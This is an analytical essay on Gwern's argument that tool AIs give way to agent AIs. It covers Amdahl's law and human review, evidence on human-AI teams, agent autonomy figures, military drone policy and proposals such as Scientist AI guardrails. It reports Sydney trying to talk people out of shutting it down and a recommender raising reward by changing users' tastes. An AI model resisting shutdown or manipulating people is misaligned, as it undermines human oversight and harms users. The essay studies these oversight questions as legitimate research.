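The most direct tests of Gwern's claim start from one pretrained model and train it for a new task in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of example answers, while RL uses the model's own attempts. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in two model families on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. RL did as well as or better than supervised fine-tuning on the new task and damaged the models' other abilities less.

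In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found the same pattern in language models and robots, and offered an explanation. A task usually has many solutions, and RL tends to settle on one close to the model's existing behaviour because it strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time. Training on fixed examples can move the model towards any solution, however distant. How much a model forgot depended closely on how far its behaviour on the new task had moved, with an R² of 0.96 according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

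Chen and colleagues attributed the advantage to training on the model's own attempts, not to other features of the RL algorithms. This fits Gwern's broader point that a learner benefits from data its own choices have produced. But the benefit is narrower than the one he claimed, because the model mainly forgets less, and the abilities it retains came from pretraining on fixed data. Chen and colleagues also suggest that data only approximately matching the model's current behaviour could provide much of the same benefit more efficiently.

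### Agency learned from text

In a different reply to the success of pretraining, Gwern argues that predicting text already teaches a model to act like an agent. People wrote the text, and people have goals, make plans and respond to obstacles, so a model that predicts them well must learn something about how they do it. GPT-3's skill at playing the part of an agent made Bostrom's warning seem less theoretical to Gwern. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he adds that imitation is a form of RL from a fixed batch of data, and points to the Decision Transformer. This model learns from recorded actions and rewards, then generates actions to match a reward the user asks for. In a later comment, he said that agency appears by default in capable systems and is difficult to keep out.

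This strengthens his case against relying on tools for safety, since a company that pretrains a pure predictor could end up with most of an agent. But it weakens his case that a system must act to learn well. If fixed text can teach both general knowledge and the rudiments of agency, RL's advantage is making that agency reliable over long tasks. Microsoft AI (2026) divides the training of MAI-Thinking-1 this way, with early stages supplying broad knowledge and RL teaching the model to reason and use tools.

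In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 appeared, Ben West asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether Karnofsky or Gwern had predicted better, in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023). JP Addison thought both had been fairly wrong. He said AI was more general than the tool camp had expected but "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had assumed so much general ability would require agency. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with that description. He argued that the models were predicting humans, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk people out of shutting it down.

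Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought that development was clearly heading towards agents. He said he would consider himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without people or keep learning after release, unless the reason was coordination to slow AI down.

The five years end in April 2028, but existing agents have already settled most of the question. Cursor says Composer 2.5 stays on its goal through hundreds of tool calls. The company has also used feedback from real users to train Composer and release an improved version several times a day, which is at least a slow form of learning after release. Addison's description was reasonable for GPT-4, which was hard to get to act on its own, but it no longer fits. His surprise still has some basis, because general ability did arrive before reliable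 agency, which Gwern's essay would not lead a reader to expect.

Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate an answer from its execution. Composer can still answer a question or write a plan without acting on it. Most of Cursor's customers evidently want more than that, since Robinson, a speaker from Cursor, said at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair that agents now bring in the vast majority of the company's revenue.

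## Competition, human oversight and the stability of tool-only AI

Gwern bases the economic case for agents on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose people review an AI's work, and the review takes a fraction r of the total time. If the AI's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

If human review takes a fraction r of a process's time, speeding up everything else can't make the process more than 1/r times as fast. If review takes half the time, for example, the process can at most double in speed. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that runs at half its possible speed loses to one that runs at full speed.

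Human review also limits a firm's output more as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour of review. Dropping the review would let the firm do 11% more jobs. (*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives 10% for such a step, but that is the saving in time, not the increase in output.) If the AI becomes ten times faster, its nine hours of work fall to 0.9, and review takes up 53% of the new 1.9-hour total. Dropping it would then let the firm do 111% more jobs, even though the reviewer is as good as before.

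Firms can get around some of this. If their jobs are independent, they can hire more reviewers, which costs money but causes no queue. They can also review only a sample, such as one job in ten. Review then averages 0.1 hours per job, and dropping it would again gain only 11%. But the other nine jobs take effect without anyone's approval, so the firm is no longer using the AI only as a tool, even though it keeps some oversight.

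### Chess, YouTube and Google Maps

Gwern's best example of people becoming unnecessary is advanced chess, in which humans play with computer help. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, played in the first such match in 1998. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players let the programs suggest moves and chose among them. In 2005 two amateurs running several programs won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers, and Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at managing the machines. Gwern says that from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

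This supports Gwern, but it also shows that people can help a machine that plays better than they do. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and human partners remained useful for roughly another decade. It is also easy to remove people from chess, because the worst a bad move can do is lose the game.

YouTube's older recommendation system predicted which video a user would watch next. Engineers then introduced REINFORCE, an RL method that makes a recommendation more likely if good results follow it. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The gain came from considering the later effects of a recommendation, which could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar videos.

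YouTube replaced prediction with reinforcement learning in its recommendation system because reinforcement learning produced better results for the company. The switch did not remove a human reviewer, since nobody had approved each recommendation under the old system either. It did create a risk, because a system rewarded for what users do later can increase its reward by changing their tastes.

People approve each step in Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, but they control less than they seem to. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which drivers who each take the fastest route make everyone slower. Suppose 4,000 people drive to a city by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, and everyone arrives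 in 65 minutes.

Now suppose an app finds a side street that leads from the first narrow road to the second in almost no time. Drivers switch to it until all 4,000 are using both narrow roads, and the trip takes 80 minutes. Going back to a wide road would take a driver 85 minutes. Everyone's trip is now 15 minutes longer than before, even though the app gave each driver correct advice that they were free to refuse.

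This supports Gwern's description of Google Maps as a "secret agent", because nobody approves the traffic that results when drivers each approve their own route. A system could fix this failure and restore the 65-minute trip by hiding the side street, but it would then be doing more of an agent's job, managing traffic instead of giving each driver the best answer.

### What human reviewers add

Gwern expects that human reviewers will eventually introduce more errors than they correct. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of this, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of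 scores.

The combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. The AI also scored 73% when classifying pictures of birds, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

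These findings are directly relevant to Karnofsky's proposal, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Karnofsky had counted on a clear summary to help users judge a tool's advice, but explanations and confidence scores did not significantly change the results. If AI continues to improve, human review will lower performance on more tasks.

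The experiments measured ordinary performance, however, and people may keep reviewers to guard against rare disasters. A reviewer who makes a few small errors but prevents one catastrophe is worth having, and an average accuracy score would hardly reflect that benefit. Gwern's doubt that airline pilots make flying safer overall has a related weakness. He observes that human error now causes most accidents, but accident figures leave out the failures that pilots corrected, so they can't show whether pilots prevent more accidents than they cause.

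People can also do more than review an AI's answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, because the two made different errors, which tended to cancel out. This is a good reason to keep doctors involved even when an AI is more accurate than any one of them, but they would have to keep making their own diagnoses, which takes more time than approving the AI's.

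People may also lose the ability to review a tool's work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, relying on an AI system makes people worse at reviewing it, and comparisons made when a tool is new will overstate how much protection people provide later.

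### How much freedom users give agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users by default to approve each action, so its users start close to Karnofsky's arrangement and can choose to leave it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Gwern would predict this increase, though some of it may come from cautious users giving up the product.

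Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between one human message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. An interruption can come too late to prevent an irreversible action, but Anthropic classified only 0.8% of its business customers' agent actions that way.

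Among those customers, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so people supervised less where checking was harder. An AI made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see everything its customers do. For example, a customer might review the work later, or the person involved might simply approve everything.

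Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The users who knew most about the subject got more than twice as many actions from each instruction as novices did, and succeeded more often. Human knowledge therefore still mattered, but people applied it mostly by giving directions. The study excluded sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of use.

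Google DeepMind's engineers remain heavily involved too. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI completed 91.3% of the company's code changes as of September 2026, but only 11.9% of the changes submitted for merging were fully autonomous. The other 88.1% needed people to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite important parts. This is strong evidence against the idea that people stop being involved as soon as AI can write the code. But a change counted as fully autonomous only if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so the 88.1% may include many changes that took people little time.

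Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. Amdahl's law helps explain how this could be true even though AI wrote most of the code. Huxiu points out that training a large model takes months and building data centres takes years. Removing the engineers would not shorten either, so Amdahl's law gives a company a reason to drop human review only when that review is the bottleneck.

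The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more dramatic account in November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called AI's help in designing and debugging its successors a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. He said people would continue to oversee the process and did not claim that it runs by itself.

### When an advantage makes tool-only AI unstable

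An arrangement is stable if nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Tool-only AI can be stable even if agents have a large advantage, because penalties can outweigh that advantage. Suppose a firm would gain 20 by switching to an agent, but would then face a 50% chance of a fine of 50. The expected fine is 25, so a firm that cares only about its average profit keeps using tools. If better AI raises the gain to 30, the firm switches. A regulator could prevent this by raising the fine to 70 or by catching more offenders.

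Whether tool-only AI lasts therefore depends on whether enforcement keeps up with the growing advantage of agents, and competition makes this harder. Suppose a firm still gains 20 by switching to agents, but now also loses 15 in business if it doesn't switch after its main rivals have. Switching is then worth 35, which exceeds the expected fine of 25. No firm would profit from breaking the rule while its rivals obeyed it, but the rule would collapse after a few firms broke it, so a long period of compliance would be poor evidence that it was secure.

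Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but insists that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. If these factors can stop adoption, the pressure alone doesn't make tool-only AI unstable. He must also show that the gains from agent AIs will eventually exceed any penalty people are willing to impose. That is plausible for governments at war, but less so for a hospital or an airline, which a regulator can close.

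Markets also penalise firms for faulty automation. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out many unwanted orders and lost about $440 million in under an hour. Gwern treats the disaster as a predictable result of competition, since a trading firm can't stay profitable with many people involved in its decisions. Knight soon lost its independence, but the industry didn't go back to having people approve each trade. The US securities regulator fined Knight for lacking adequate automatic checks on its orders, which pushed firms towards better-controlled agents instead of tools.

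### The promise about military drones

Gwern mainly uses drones to test whether a promise to keep people in control can survive competition. In the essay he describes an air force short of drone pilots, operators who end up approving decisions without real scrutiny, and a Pentagon moving towards full autonomy while denying it. In 2021 he wrote that events had proved him right. He said the Pentagon had retreated from its promise that people would always authorise attacks, and now asked only for principles such as being "equitable" or "traceable". He added that autonomous drones might already be killing people in Libya.

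The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. The ethical principles Gwern mocked supplemented the directive in 2020. The January 2023 revision of the directive kept the phrase about human judgment and required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency.

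Officials had promised more in public. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not delegate the decision to kill to a machine. But he made an exception for tasks faster than human reactions, such as electronic warfare, and warned that a less scrupulous rival might force the country to reconsider. Speed and competition are the two pressures Gwern describes.

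The evidence from Libya is also weaker than Gwern implied. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used a Turkish-made drone able to attack without a link to its operator, but the panel did not establish that one had chosen and killed a person by itself. Jamming in the war in Ukraine has since provided a stronger reason for autonomy, because it can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish an attack after losing that link is valuable even if its judgement is worse than a person's.

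Gwern was right about the direction of military policy and the reasons for it, but he wrongly presented the shift as the collapse of a firm rule, since the formal policy had permitted autonomous weapons since 2012. The drone case is therefore not evidence of whether a binding limit with real penalties would have held.

### Alternatives to unrestricted agents

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not take the form of a general agent. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives a sympathetic account. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, whereas engineers built cars, cranes and guns. In the same way, companies could build separate superhuman services for translation, invention and strategy, none of which would have goals of its own. These services would also help people detect and contain dangerous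 agents, so the plan doesn't require everyone to refrain from building them.

The reviewer, Scott Alexander, wondered whether some tasks need general knowledge, and whether agents might be easier to train than services. He also thought there would be pressure to build agents because they are more effective, and could not understand why Drexler disagreed. The first worry has proved well founded, since one pretrained model can now translate, write software and give strategic advice. Drexler's idea of limited tasks has held up better. A coding agent that finishes a job and stops is an agent by Gwern's definition, but it isn't pursuing a goal of its own across the economy.

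The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general system without agency, which they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals and would not be rewarded for the effects of its answers. It could help with research, and Bengio and colleagues also suggested using it as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

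The guardrail is a promising answer to Gwern's economic argument because it doesn't have to compete with agents. An automatic check could keep pace with them, so a firm would gain much less by removing it than by removing a human reviewer. But people would no longer approve each action, and safety would depend on the accuracy of its estimates. Anyone with access to such a system could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and have another program carry out the answers. Keeping it free of agency therefore requires controlling how people use it as well as how they train it.

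In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without approving every action. They point to methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shutdown when something goes wrong. They expect businesses to want these methods because a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes. Anthropic found that 80% of its business customers' agent actions came from systems that appeared to have at least one safeguard.

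Self-driving taxis show how safety can be a commercial advantage. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service, while Cruise's more cautious rival Waymo continued to expand. Waymo's cars are still agents, though, since nobody approves each turn they make.

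Cruise failed because the harm was obvious and regulators could trace it to one company. YouTube would face no such penalty if its recommendations gradually changed what people wanted to watch. Viewers might never notice, and the company would earn more from them.
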